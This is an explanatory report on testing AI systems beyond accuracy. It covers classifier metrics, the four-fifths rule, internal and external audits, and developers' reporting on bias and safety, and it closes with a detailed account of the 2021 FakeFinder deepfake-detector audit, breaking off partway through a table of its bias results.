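# Testing AI beyond accuracy, and turning fairness and safety frameworks into audit steps

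## Accuracy, audits and frameworks explained

An AI audit is a documented examination of an AI system against stated questions or criteria. The auditors may work for the organisation that built the system or come from outside it, and they may start before release or after something has gone wrong. Developers usually have a simpler measure available, accuracy, which is the share of all cases in which a model's output is correct. A highly accurate model can still make most of its mistakes about one group of people, or be easy to break into.

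Governments and companies have published many documents, usually called frameworks, that set out principles or questions for responsible AI. They usually do not prescribe tests or pass marks, so an auditor still has to decide which test to run, on what data, and what result would count as a failure.

### How a classifier gets its score

Many of the systems that auditors examine are classifiers, models that sort cases into categories, such as fake or genuine for videos and spam or legitimate for emails. Developers build a classifier by giving a program thousands of examples labelled with the right answers, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs closely match those answers. Because the model may simply have memorised these examples, developers score it on others they held back.

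Google's *Datasets*, a lesson for people learning to build models, divides data into three parts. The model learns from a training set, developers check their progress on a validation set while they are still making changes, and a test set supplies the final score. A test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each time developers adjust the model after seeing a result, they fit it a little more closely to the quirks of that set. Duplicates can also inflate the score. Google describes a spam filter that scores 99% on its test set, where many of the emails turn out to be copies of training emails. Even a test set without these problems may differ from the material the model meets in use. How well a score carries over to a hospital ward, for example, depends on how closely the test examples resemble the patients there.

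A classifier with two categories can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Take spam as the "positive" category, the thing the filter is there to find. Spam that it flags is a true positive (TP), and a legitimate email that it lets through is a true negative (TN). A legitimate email that it flags is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and spam that it lets through is a false negative (FN), or miss. The common measures are ratios of these counts:

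- Accuracy is (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all cases that the model gets right.
- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN). Among cases that are truly negative, it is the share that the model wrongly flags.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is TP / (TP + FN). Among cases that are truly positive, it is the share that the model finds.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of the model's flags that are correct.

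Most classifiers produce a score for each case, and somebody chooses a cut-off above which the case counts as positive. Raising the cut-off tends to reduce false alarms but increase misses. One curve in Google's *Classification* shows a spam filter that, at one cut-off, catches about 75% of the spam and wrongly flags about 25% of the legitimate mail. At a lower cut-off, it catches about 95% and wrongly flags about 40%. Someone who would rather delete some spam by hand than lose a message from a client would choose the higher cut-off.

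AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off, so AUC does not depend on choosing one. This makes it useful for comparing two models before a cut-off is chosen, at least where, as Google advises, the numbers of positives and negatives are roughly balanced. But people act on the cases a model flags, which depend on the cut-off. Even a high AUC does not show how many false alarms there will be or whom they will affect.

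Accuracy can reasonably serve as the default metric because it uses all four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives). Google accepts it as a coarse measure of quality when the two categories are about equal in size, but recommends a different metric when one category is much rarer or one kind of mistake is more serious, as in most real applications.

### Two accurate models that fail

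Suppose a company has a deepfake detector, a model that flags videos in which someone has used AI to fake a person's appearance. The company runs it on 1,000 genuine videos, so every video it flags is a false positive.

| | Genuine videos | Wrong flags | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Group B | 100 | 13 | 13% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 31 | 3.1% |

The detector is right about 969 videos out of 1,000, an accuracy of 96.9%, but a genuine video of someone in group B is six and a half times as likely to set off a false alarm as one of someone in group A. The overall error rate is an average weighted by group size, 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 13% = 3.1%, so the smaller a group is, the less its errors affect overall accuracy. If group B supplied only 1% of the test videos, with the same error rates, accuracy would rise to 97.9% even though the detector had not improved for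 anyone.

The gap is also unlikely to be bad luck. If group B's true false-alarm rate were 2%, we would expect two false alarms in its 100 videos, and the chance of thirteen or more would be below one in a million. These figures are invented, but in *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*, Andrea Brennen of IQT Labs reported a gap about as wide for one of the models in FakeFinder, a real deepfake detector. IQT Labs audited three AI tools between 2021 and 2023.

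If a medical condition affects 2% of patients, a model that outputs "no" for every patient is 98% accurate. Among 1,000 patients, it is right about the 980 who are healthy and wrong about the 20 who are ill. Its recall is zero because it finds none of the 20. Its false positive rate is also zero, which on its own would look like a perfect result.

A second model finds 15 of the 20 ill people and raises 40 false alarms among the healthy. Its accuracy is lower, at 95.5%, so anyone choosing on accuracy alone would pick the useless model. But only 15 of the better model's 55 flags are correct, a precision of 27%. Whether a hospital can accept that depends on what follows a flag. Forty unnecessary blood tests may be acceptable for finding 15 ill people if the test is cheap, but 40 unnecessary operations are certainly not.

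No single metric can replace accuracy, so an auditor has to know what might go wrong before choosing what to measure. Splitting the results by group would not help the hospital, since the "no" model has zero recall in every group. The video company could not measure recall at all, because its test contained no fakes. AUC would expose the "no" model, which gives every patient the same score and therefore gets 0.5, since ties count as half. But the video company could not calculate AUC either, because it requires both genuine and fake videos.

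### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio, or adverse impact ratio, is one group's rate of a given outcome divided by a comparison group's rate. Employment lawyers used it long before anyone sold AI hiring tools. If a screening tool passes 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 35% / 50% = 0.7. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The tool would have had to pass 40 women to reach 0.8, so it would need a closer look.

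The rule dates from guidelines issued in 1978. The version later maintained by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. A smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap might not count if it rested on small numbers. For example, if an employer hires two of four men and one of four women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.5, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1.

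In December 2026 the agency approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* gives the vote as 2-1 and notes that employers can still be liable under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act for disparate impact, meaning practices that fall harder on one group whatever the intention. Auditors can still divide one rate by another, but they can no longer cite a federal agency to justify the 0.8 threshold.

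### What an accuracy score leaves out

Bias escapes an accuracy score through averaging, as the video example showed. Safety, security and legal exposure escape it for other reasons.

An accuracy score gives every mistake the same weight, but safety depends on how much each mistake harms people. A missed spam email that wastes a few seconds counts as one error, as does a missed infection that can kill someone. Brennen treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the harm it causes, and argues that the harm only becomes clear once the auditor has a use case in view, meaning the specific task, users and setting for the model.

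Accuracy tests miss security problems because test sets normally consist of ordinary examples, while an attacker chooses the input. An attacker may also ignore the model and attack the software around it. Brennen thinks these software attacks deserve more attention than they get, because attackers often take the easiest way in, and the choice of where to host a model can matter more than any trick for fooling it.

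Legal exposure can arise from facts unrelated to the model's predictions. Under the 1978 guidelines, regulators would treat a hiring procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer had validated it, for instance with data showing that it predicted job performance. Where two procedures served about equally well, the employer was supposed to use the one with the smaller adverse impact. An accuracy test on the chosen tool could not show whether the employer had met this requirement, because the answer depended partly on the other tool. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how these requirements may apply to employers that select people with AI.

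Data can also be a legal problem, even when a model gets every test case right. The *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), a guide for staff of U.S. intelligence agencies, includes questions about which laws and contracts govern the data behind a model. It gives the example of personal data covered by the Privacy Act, which an agency should use only for purposes compatible with its original reason for collecting the data.

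### Audits from inside and outside

Audits are used to find such failures, and their results depend partly on who conducts them. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 audit practitioners and catalogued 390 audit tools. They define internal auditors as people who belong to the organisation but are separate from the teams that build the product. Internal auditors get better access and more cooperation than outsiders do. The danger is "audit washing", in which an audit gives unwarranted reassurance about a system.

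External auditors include journalists, academics, lawyers, regulators and campaign groups. They often cannot see enough of a system to judge it properly. Even so, early external audits of facial recognition and criminal risk scoring fuelled campaigns that in some cases led to changes in the systems. For testing alone, the terms are first-party evaluation, done by the developer, and third-party evaluation, done by an outside body.

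Ojewale and colleagues divide an audit into seven stages, which include discovering harms, setting standards, communicating results and pressing for changes, as well as running tests. They found many tools for evaluation but far fewer for some other stages; their catalogue has 45 for discovering harms. This imbalance matters because a team with good measuring software but no clear idea of the harm will tend to measure whatever the software measures. They also cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit, which suggests that most auditors were devising their own procedures. The 7% figure is a few years old and may have risen.

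### From a framework sentence to an audit step

An audit step is a concrete action with a method, data, a threshold for concern and a person responsible. Frameworks mostly lack this detail. The U.S. Intelligence Community says its guide is "not a checklist", and most of it consists of questions. One section covers mitigating "undesired bias", defined as bias that could undermine the validity and reliability of analysis, harm individuals or affect civil liberties. (The agencies say "undesired" because they deliberately skew some of their data towards foreign intelligence targets and away from information on US persons.) Teams must ask themselves which metrics are correct, whether users would tolerate the margin of error, and how much bias they are willing to accept, but the guide doesn't answer these questions. The only test it unconditionally requires before deployment is for accuracy, and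 each team sets its own required level.

Brennen, whose group used this framework to guide its three audits, objects that it doesn't specify how to test a model for bias or when an auditor should flag the result as a significant risk. That is true, but the framework is vague because it has to cover both basic office tasks and highly sensitive intelligence analysis. No single pass mark would suit both, so someone has to turn the framework into specific tests and thresholds for each use case.

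If the video company from the earlier example is told to mitigate undesired bias, it has to decide several things before anyone can test for that bias.

- Which groups? The 1978 guidelines listed sexes, races and ethnic groups for employers to track. The intelligence framework has no such list. People in videos have not filled in a form either, so someone must also decide how to assign them to groups.
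- Which error? A false alarm discredits a genuine recording, and a miss lets a fake pass as real. The company could bring false alarms level across groups and still have very uneven misses.
- Which data? A test set that mirrors the company's existing videos would again be nine-tenths group A. With only 100 videos from group B, each extra false alarm moves that group's rate by a full percentage point, so the company probably needs to collect more of them on purpose.
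- Which threshold for concern? Borrowing the four-fifths rule does not settle it. The detector leaves 98% of group A's genuine videos alone and 87% of group B's, an impact ratio of 0.89, which passes. Counting wrong flags instead gives 13% / 2% = 6.5, an enormous disparity, from the same thirty-one mistakes.
- Who decides? Reducing the gap may cost some overall accuracy. The data scientist who built the detector, the manager who sells it and the lawyer who would defend it may well disagree about how much to give up, and one of them needs the authority to hold back a release.

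With those choices made, the instruction might require the test lead to run the detector before each release on 1,000 genuine videos from each group on an agreed list, using the same cut-off as customers, and to report every group's false positive rate. If any rate is more than double the lowest, the release waits until the head of product and the company's lawyer have signed a written decision. The detector in the example would fail, with a false positive rate of 13% for one group and 2% for another. A critic might think double is far too lenient, or 1,000 videos too few, but would have a specific number to dispute.

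## What AI developers test for and why accuracy comes first

Data scientists far too often test only for accuracy, according to *When AI Fails*, a 2021 white paper by IQT Labs and BNH.AI, a law firm that specialises in AI liability. The science writer Shannon Fischer summed up the paper in roughly those terms in *Interrogating RoBERTa*, adding that models often need rigorous testing for safety, vulnerability and bias.

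Brennen and Ashley report in *AI Assurance* that 95% of a collection of 169 AI failures, which occurred between 1988 and 2021 and reached the news, were unintentional. Some models failed because nobody had validated them properly, others because nobody had noticed a bias in the training data. People also misread results or expected too much of a tool. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) still draws on this analysis and lists discrimination and user error among the unintentional failures.

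This collection of 169 failed systems suggests that AI systems usually fail without an attacker's involvement. It cannot show how common accuracy-only testing is, because it leaves out every system that worked. Even if the developers of all 169 systems had tested only for accuracy, nearly all other developers might have done the same, and then the habit would not explain why these systems in particular failed.

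The press also learns of only some failures, as Brennen and Ashley acknowledge. Reporters are more likely to hear about a fatal crash than about a loan model that turns down slightly too many people. Someone who has secretly copied a model has no reason to announce it, so the true share of attacks may be above 5%. BNH.AI also sells advice on AI risk, which gives it an interest in finding that developers test too little.

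The range of causes does fit with CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, another analysis of AI incidents, by a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET found that many harms involved single-purpose systems, not just powerful general ones. It also warned that safeguards aimed only at the model could miss harms that come from poor integration or poor human oversight.

Andrew Burt, a co-founder of BNH.AI, told Fischer that five to ten data scientists can build a model that affects hundreds of thousands of people, if not millions. He said they often do not fully understand the legal implications, and that many just search for the best fairness metrics and implement what they find. Engineers who design car brakes also affect millions of people, but they follow safety standards that somebody else wrote, whereas data science teams often choose their own tests.

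### What developers report about their models

Measuring how common testing beyond accuracy is requires a sample that isn't made up of failures. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) provides one for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties.

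The researchers scored the material on seven topics. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test or repeat it. They adapted the scale for environmental and financial costs. Two people independently scored 390 of the items and gave the same score to 85% of them.

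The table gives the share of release reports that scored 0 on each topic, and the number of third-party results that Reuel and colleagues found.

| Topic | Release reports with no evaluation | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
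| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

First-party results averaged 0.77 and third-party results averaged 2.64. The 0.77 appears to include results that developers published after release. The release reports alone averaged about 0.56.

These averages exaggerate the gap. The researchers scored every release report on all seven topics, giving it a zero wherever it was silent, but counted an outside source only towards topics it had evaluated. They also found outside work by searching for these topics, with terms such as "stereotype", "toxic" and "carbon", and a whole paper about bias will naturally describe its bias test in detail. If we ignore the zeros, the release reports average about 1.7, which is much closer to 2.64 but still well below it.

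The scores also measure reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer with a score of 0 may have run a careful test and kept the result private, while a score of 3 may reflect a detailed description of a bad test. Some results are also published late, as when OpenAI released fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after the model. Reuel and colleagues also excluded evaluations outside their seven topics, such as those on biosecurity, so a low score does not mean that a developer tested only performance.

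The average score for bias reporting in release reports fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, and was 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. It recovered to 1.09 the next quarter, but that average covers only 11 releases, so a single report scoring 3 instead of 0 would move it by 0.27. Scores for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later and did not recover.

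Part of the decline may reflect a change in who was publishing, since the number of releases rose from four in the third quarter of 2022 to 22 in the third quarter of 2024. Comparisons within one company avoid this problem. Meta reported its bias evaluations in detail for its early language models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the data. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

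They also interviewed ten people who develop or evaluate models, mostly in North America. One, at a for-profit company, said bias was not a priority and that "given the current political climate" the company downplayed it. The same person said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

### The case for starting with accuracy

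Developers have good reasons to test accuracy first. Two teams that use the same test set can compare their models with one number, and so can a customer choosing between them. The test is also cheap, because scoring a model on examples held back from training requires no new data or staff.

An inaccurate model is also rarely safe or fair. If the video company from the previous section replaced its deepfake detector with a coin toss, both groups would have the same false positive rate of 50%, but both would be worse off. People in group B would face nearly four times as many false alarms, since the old detector wrongly flagged 13% of their genuine videos.

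Testing accuracy first therefore makes sense, because if a model fails, the company can avoid paying for a bias study and a security test. But this argument only supports the order of the tests, and passing the first is no reason to skip the others.

### Why testing often stops there

Part of the explanation lies in how developers build models. The training program works to reduce a single number, called the loss, which averages the model's errors over all the examples. If nine-tenths of the examples come from group A, then

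loss = 0.9 × (average loss for A) + 0.1 × (average loss for B).

An improvement for group A therefore counts nine times as much as an equal improvement for group B. Developers can add a penalty for the gap between the groups, but they have to choose its weight themselves because the data does not determine it.

Some developers also judge fairness by accuracy. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. The interviewees concentrated on meeting clients' needs and on high accuracy, in the broad sense of an overall performance score, usually F1, which combines precision and recall. Several at first confused fairness with accuracy. One said of a Covid-19 dataset that if accuracy was above 80%, "then the model is fair". Most gave better answers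 as the interviews went on, sometimes after the interviewer had explained the term. The recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so the interviewees are probably more typical of developers than volunteers for a study of AI ethics would be.

Benchmarks and competitions reinforce the focus on a headline score. A benchmark is a standard test on which anyone can compare models, and a competition needs a way to rank its entrants. Five of the six models inside FakeFinder were the top entries in one such competition. An entrant who accepts a slightly lower score to narrow a gap between groups will drop in the ranking unless the organisers also measure that gap. Customers add to the pressure because, as Reuel and colleagues note, they commonly choose a model on its published results without running their own tests.

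Testing for bias also requires knowing which group each person belongs to, which an accuracy test does not. Holstein and colleagues found in 2019, from interviews and a survey of 267 practitioners, that teams were trying to audit their models with limited demographic data. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners, found that restrictions on collecting demographic data still make it hard for companies to recruit test users from particular groups.

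Of the 26 practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed, 12 described data problems as an obstacle to fairness. One could see only about 40% of the data held by organisations such as banks. Another had too few images of women and dark-skinned people. The company sensibly set up its own team to create and label more, but this is much more expensive than rerunning an accuracy test.

Even with the data in hand, developers may not agree on what to measure. "Unsafe" is harder to define than "correct", which has a fairly clear meaning for a deepfake detector because a video is either fake or genuine. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who said it was difficult to get different raters to give the same answer a consistent safety rating. The developers were also unsure how to make benchmark results carry over to real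 use. Five interviews are too few to show how widespread these problems are.

There are too many measures of fairness, and they can conflict. Boufaied and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. If its positive predictions are equally reliable for Black and white defendants, its error rates cannot also be equal for both groups.

The conflict comes from arithmetic. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, with 80% recall and 80% precision for both. In one group 500 people are truly positive, and in the other 200 are.

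- In the group with 500 positives, it finds 400 of them and raises 100 false alarms among the 500 negatives, a false positive rate of 20%.
- In the group with 200 positives, it finds 160 of them and raises 40 false alarms among the 800 negatives, a false positive rate of 5%.

The tool treats both groups equally on two measures of fairness, but on a third it is four times as harsh to one group. Better engineering will not remove this conflict unless it makes the tool nearly perfect, so someone has to choose which measure matters most for the use case.

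Generative models add another difficulty, because test results also depend on the wording of the prompts and the filters around the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in these models, reports that the same model can receive opposite verdicts under different test procedures. A company could presumably get a favorable result by choosing its test procedure.

Many developers faced with this choice use a software toolkit that calculates fairness metrics. Deng and colleagues cite 2023 work by Balayn and others, in which practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to justify the model. In a 2022 study by Deng and others, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the data field for sex, which often fails because other fields, such as occupation, can reveal much the same information. Both findings support Burt's complaint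 about developers who search for the best metric and implement it.

Companies often make no one responsible for testing AI beyond accuracy. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other development. Teams are short-staffed and often have to fit their evaluations into the product team's schedule. In regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, some organisations formally require fairness testing but rarely assign people who know how to do it. Startups tend to have even less time for it.

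The figure of 120 refers to studies, not companies, and most of the evidence comes from interviews. People who work on responsible AI may well say that their employers underfund it, as people in most departments would say about their own work. But other evidence supports their claim. Ten of the practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed, few of them specialists in ethics, said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements. One said everything happened through internal meetings. It is hard to see how anyone could fail a model for not meeting a requirement that nobody has written down.

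A company may also prefer not to know about its system's flaws, because a written finding that a hiring tool works badly for women could become evidence in a lawsuit. An accuracy score of 94%, by contrast, can be used in advertising. According to Fischer, Burt's clients often resist audits. Reuel and colleagues found that developers reported least where bad results could harm their reputation or attract regulators, and suggest legal protection for those who report in good faith. Their interviews are better evidence about publishing than about testing, since a company can test privately without publishing the results.

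The law can also push companies towards testing. Deng and colleagues describe compliance as one of the main arguments practitioners use to get funding for this work, and studies of European practitioners, who often cite EU rules, show consistently higher awareness. The law's effect may depend on what it requires. If it only punishes bad outcomes, not knowing can look safer, but if it requires the test itself, a company breaks the law by not testing.

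Of these causes, incentives probably matter more than the lack of good measures. Developers reported environmental costs in some detail in 2022 and then mostly stopped, even though they still knew how to measure electricity use. Sensitive content is also a complex concept, yet half of the release reports cover it, more than any other topic in the study. One interviewee said this was because companies worry more about toxic output damaging their reputation than about bias. The exceptions are privacy and the treatment of data workers, for which Reuel and colleagues think reliable methods are still missing.

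### How practice has changed

The criticism of developers in *When AI Fails* was more justified in 2021 than it is now. In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners had never tested for fairness. Some found biases "by happenstance", and others started informal assessments after casual conversations at work. Most testing that did happen followed a public scandal or depended on one determined employee.

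Studies published since 2023 describe more regular fairness testing. Some companies have their own procedures for it, and some developers call it habitual. Many practitioners now use open-source toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 in their daily work, though few knew of them before 2022. Madaio and colleagues found in 2024 that data scientists and product managers were adapting fairness checklists to their own projects, whereas earlier research had found that such checklists went largely unused. Attitudes also seem to have shifted. A larger share of practitioners considered fairness important in a 2024 survey by Oldfield and colleagues than in a 2019 study by Holstein and colleagues, although the two samples differed.

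Other recent interviews are less encouraging. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), based on interviews with 22 practitioners, found that they often lacked clear guidelines and usable tools. More than half of the 26 people in the study by Boufaied and colleagues had no formal technique for promoting fairness, and several said they just looked at the data.

Both accounts may be accurate. About 80% of the studies in the review included participants from the United States, and many focused on people who already worked on responsible AI, often at large companies. A specialist at such a company may have a dedicated testing pipeline, while a developer at a small firm may have only a spreadsheet and little time.

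The standard fairness toolkits are less useful for chatbots because developers designed them for classifiers. A loan classifier either approves an application or does not, but a chatbot can treat two people differently through its tone or what it leaves out. One practitioner told Boufaied and colleagues about testing a chatbot by sending it the same query as a Christian and as a Muslim, and calling it fair if the results were equal. The chatbot behaved differently depending on the phrasing, so the team reworded the queries many times and picked those that made it react least to sensitive attributes. That may be a reasonable way to choose prompts for a product, but if the team then used the same queries to test for bias, it would be using the ones least likely to reveal it.

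## The FakeFinder deepfake detector and its audit

Between July and September 2021, Andrea Brennen and Ryan Ashley of IQT Labs audited FakeFinder, a deepfake detector that their colleagues had built. IQT Labs belongs to In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies. Brennen specialises in human-centred design, and Ashley is a software engineer and cybersecurity expert. BNH.AI advised them and ran the bias tests.

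The FakeFinder audit is the fullest published example of auditors turning a framework into tests, partly because most audits are kept confidential. In *What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias*, Hall (2022) explains that BNH.AI can almost never discuss its work because most of it is legally privileged, but that IQT Labs shared summaries.

### Six models from two contests

FakeFinder runs six models built by others. A user uploads a video, each model scores how likely the video is to be a deepfake, and a web page shows the six scores and a combined score. IQT Labs wanted non-programmers to be able to use models that had done well in competitions.

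Five of the models (Selimsef, WM, NTechLab, Eighteen Years Old and The Medics) took the top five places in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which drew 2,114 teams. The sixth, Boken, won a smaller contest called DeeperForensics. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook filmed paid actors, swapped their faces, and gave the teams 119,154 ten-second clips to train on. Facebook then ranked the models on 10,000 clips that no team had seen, half of them from the internet.

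The winners beat a large field but were not very good. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021), by another group at Facebook, reports that the winners' accuracy on the unseen clips was no more than 70%, where guessing at random would score 50%. On the internet clips alone, the best AUC was 0.734.

### Ten sections of questions, three months

The auditors used the AI ethics framework that the U.S. Intelligence Community had released a year earlier, which has ten sections of questions. Some questions are very broad, such as "Who will benefit? Who or what will be at risk?" Others are more technical, such as whether anyone has tested the AI for security threats at "any/all levels of its stack", from the model down to the software that runs it.

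In *What happened when we audited a deepfake detection tool called FakeFinder*, Brennen and Ashley say that three months was too short to answer every question properly. They kept the four sections on goals and risks, human judgment, undesired bias, and testing, and dropped the six on legal obligations, version tracking, documentation, explainability, periodic review, and long-term responsibility. They then examined the tool from the perspectives of ethics, user experience, bias, and cybersecurity.

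The audit left out a lot, but Brennen told Fischer that the team could have spent "an infinite amount of time" on it, and that auditing will become a practical routine only if a few people can finish an audit by a deadline. A short audit that covers four topics in depth is probably more useful than one that answers every question superficially, as long as the auditors say which questions they skipped.

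### Ethics: who could the tool harm?

In *An "ethical matrix" for FakeFinder*, Brennen and Ashley began by choosing a use case in which an intelligence analyst sifts through found videos and gives the manipulated ones extra scrutiny.

They then filled in an ethical matrix, an exercise that Cathy O'Neil and Hanna Gunn describe in a book chapter on AI ethics. It is a grid with one row for each group that a tool could affect and three columns, for autonomy, well-being and justice. The auditors have to write something in every cell, including the ones that would not have occurred to them. Their six rows were:

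- the team that built FakeFinder
- the people who built the six models
- future users
- the people filmed for the training data
- the people who appear in uploaded videos
- Facebook, as the owner of the data.

The auditors interviewed the FakeFinder team to help fill in the matrix and marked the worst concerns in red. Because the two of them might have missed some harms, they showed it to a lawyer, a disinformation expert, an AI policy specialist and a media ethicist, none of whom were connected to the tool. After those conversations, they drew a second matrix about false positives and false negatives, with new rows for media consumers and people who make videos.

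The auditors identified two main risks: users could not see what criteria FakeFinder applied, and the tool might treat some groups of people in the videos worse than others. They recommended showing the criteria in the interface and fixing any bias before anyone used the tool for real decisions. They also wanted any organisation adopting FakeFinder to write a policy on how staff may use the results, including how high a score must be before anyone acts on it.

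The matrix turned a vague instruction to consider risks into a specific worry about the people in uploaded videos, which the auditors could then test, though it produced no numbers itself. The auditors reasoned about those people's interests with help from experts, but they seem to have consulted nobody from that group.

### User experience: what does "fake" mean?

The auditors wanted to know whether an analyst would understand a FakeFinder score, so they compared the information users got from the interface and documentation with the models' training data.

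The fakes in Facebook's training data all appeared to be face swaps, in which software puts one person's face on another's body. The models had therefore learned to detect face swaps, but users could not learn this from the interface or documentation. An analyst might upload a video in which only the voice was fake, get a low score, and take it as evidence that the video was genuine. The fix was to state on the screen what the models detect, which takes very little work.

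The auditors suspected that the training fakes were all face swaps, and they were right. Dolhansky and colleagues, who built the dataset, call it a face swap dataset and did not count clips with faked audio as deepfakes. The auditors were probably wrong that the contest's test set also included "cheapfakes", videos doctored with simple tricks such as changing the frame rate. Facebook did change the frame rate of some clips, but as one of many random distortions, like blurring or rotation, that it added to make the test harder.

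FakeFinder's builders also knew about the limitation. IQT Labs announced the tool in a blog post that described its purpose as detecting whether someone had altered a video "to feature a different person's face", but the page where an analyst would read the score did not include that information. An accuracy test could not have revealed this problem, because the models were doing what their builders had trained them to do.

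### Security: the software around the models

For security, the auditors worked from the framework's question about testing every level of the stack. In *A deep dive into the cybersecurity portion of our FakeFinder audit*, Ashley and Brennen began with a diagram of the system, which needs at least eight cloud servers and shared storage. They listed the outside software libraries each part relies on, looked them up in public databases of known flaws, and checked whether an attacker could exploit any of those flaws in FakeFinder. Ashley then read the source code to look for mistakes.

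The reading was slow, but it uncovered a very severe flaw in how the software handled user input, which could have let an outsider take over the system without logging in. The auditors also found a weakness that exposed the models. They recommended repairing the code, warning affected users, switching off developer-only settings, encrypting traffic between the servers and automating the set-up to reduce user mistakes.

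The auditors say they would have liked to try fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, but found few ready-made tools for doing this with video. They also say they checked only the configuration that the documentation recommends. The flaws they describe are all in the software around the models, and they report no attempt to fool a model with a specially altered video, so part of the framework's question remained unanswered.

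FakeFinder was a prototype, and many of these faults are common in prototypes. The auditors were concerned that someone would mistake it for a finished product.

### How the auditors tested for bias

A model that learns from faces also takes in information about race and sex, even if no one labels it. Brennen and Ashley had read the Facebook study by Hazirbas and colleagues, which found that the contest's winning models did worse on people with darker skin. But they were unsure how to test for bias themselves, so they asked BNH.AI for a legally defensible method.

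The auditors used part of a preview dataset that Facebook had released before the contest. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019) describes 5,214 clips made from footage of 66 actors, about 78% of them fake. The dataset had no labels for race or sex, so the auditors assigned them by eye, classifying each person as East Asian, Black, South Asian or White, and as female or male.

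Face swaps make labelling harder because the face and the body can belong to people of different races. In *Do deepfakes discriminate?*, Brennen and Ashley report finding no precedent for choosing between the two, so they had the Selimsef model tested on both faces and bodies, each with training clips and then with test clips. Because the results for faces and bodies were similar, they used only faces for the NTechLab model.

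BNH.AI applied three tests to each model:

- The impact ratio compared how often the model flagged each group's clips as fake, with White people as the comparison group for race and men for sex.
- Differential validity means that a model performs better for some groups than for others. To look for it, BNH.AI calculated accuracy and the error rates for each group and divided them by the comparison group's figures.
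- A t-test checks whether the gap between two groups' average scores is larger than chance would usually produce. BNH.AI used the scores of correctly detected fakes and the conventional 5% level of significance.

BNH.AI took the 0.8 threshold for the impact ratio from the four-fifths rule. In their slides on the audit, *Do Deepfakes Discriminate?*, Hall and Burt (2022) add an upper limit of 1.25 (1 / 0.8) and apply the same range to the ratios of accuracy and error rates.

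Both models failed the impact ratio test for South Asian faces and passed it for the other groups. Their error rates varied more across groups. Selimsef was wrong more often about the protected groups than about White people, and more often about men than about women. NTechLab's false positive rate for East Asian faces was 644% of its rate for White faces, so it was more than six times as likely to flag a genuine video as fake if the person shown was East Asian rather than White.

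### Why the impact ratio missed the gap

The underlying rates can be calculated from the ratios Hall and Burt give. NTechLab raised no false alarms about Black faces, so its true negative rate for them was 100%. That was 1.005 times the rate for White faces, so the rate for White faces was about 99.5% and their false positive rate was about 0.5%. Multiplying 0.5% by 6.438, the unrounded ratio, gives a false positive rate of 3.2% for East Asian faces. The same method yields the other rates in this table, which covers NTechLab's results on training clips.

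| Faces | Accuracy | Fakes missed | Genuine clips flagged | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 98.3% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1 (comparison group) |
| East Asian | 98.8% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 1.004 |
| Black | 95.3% | 6.8% | 0% | 0.821 |
| South Asian | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.694 |

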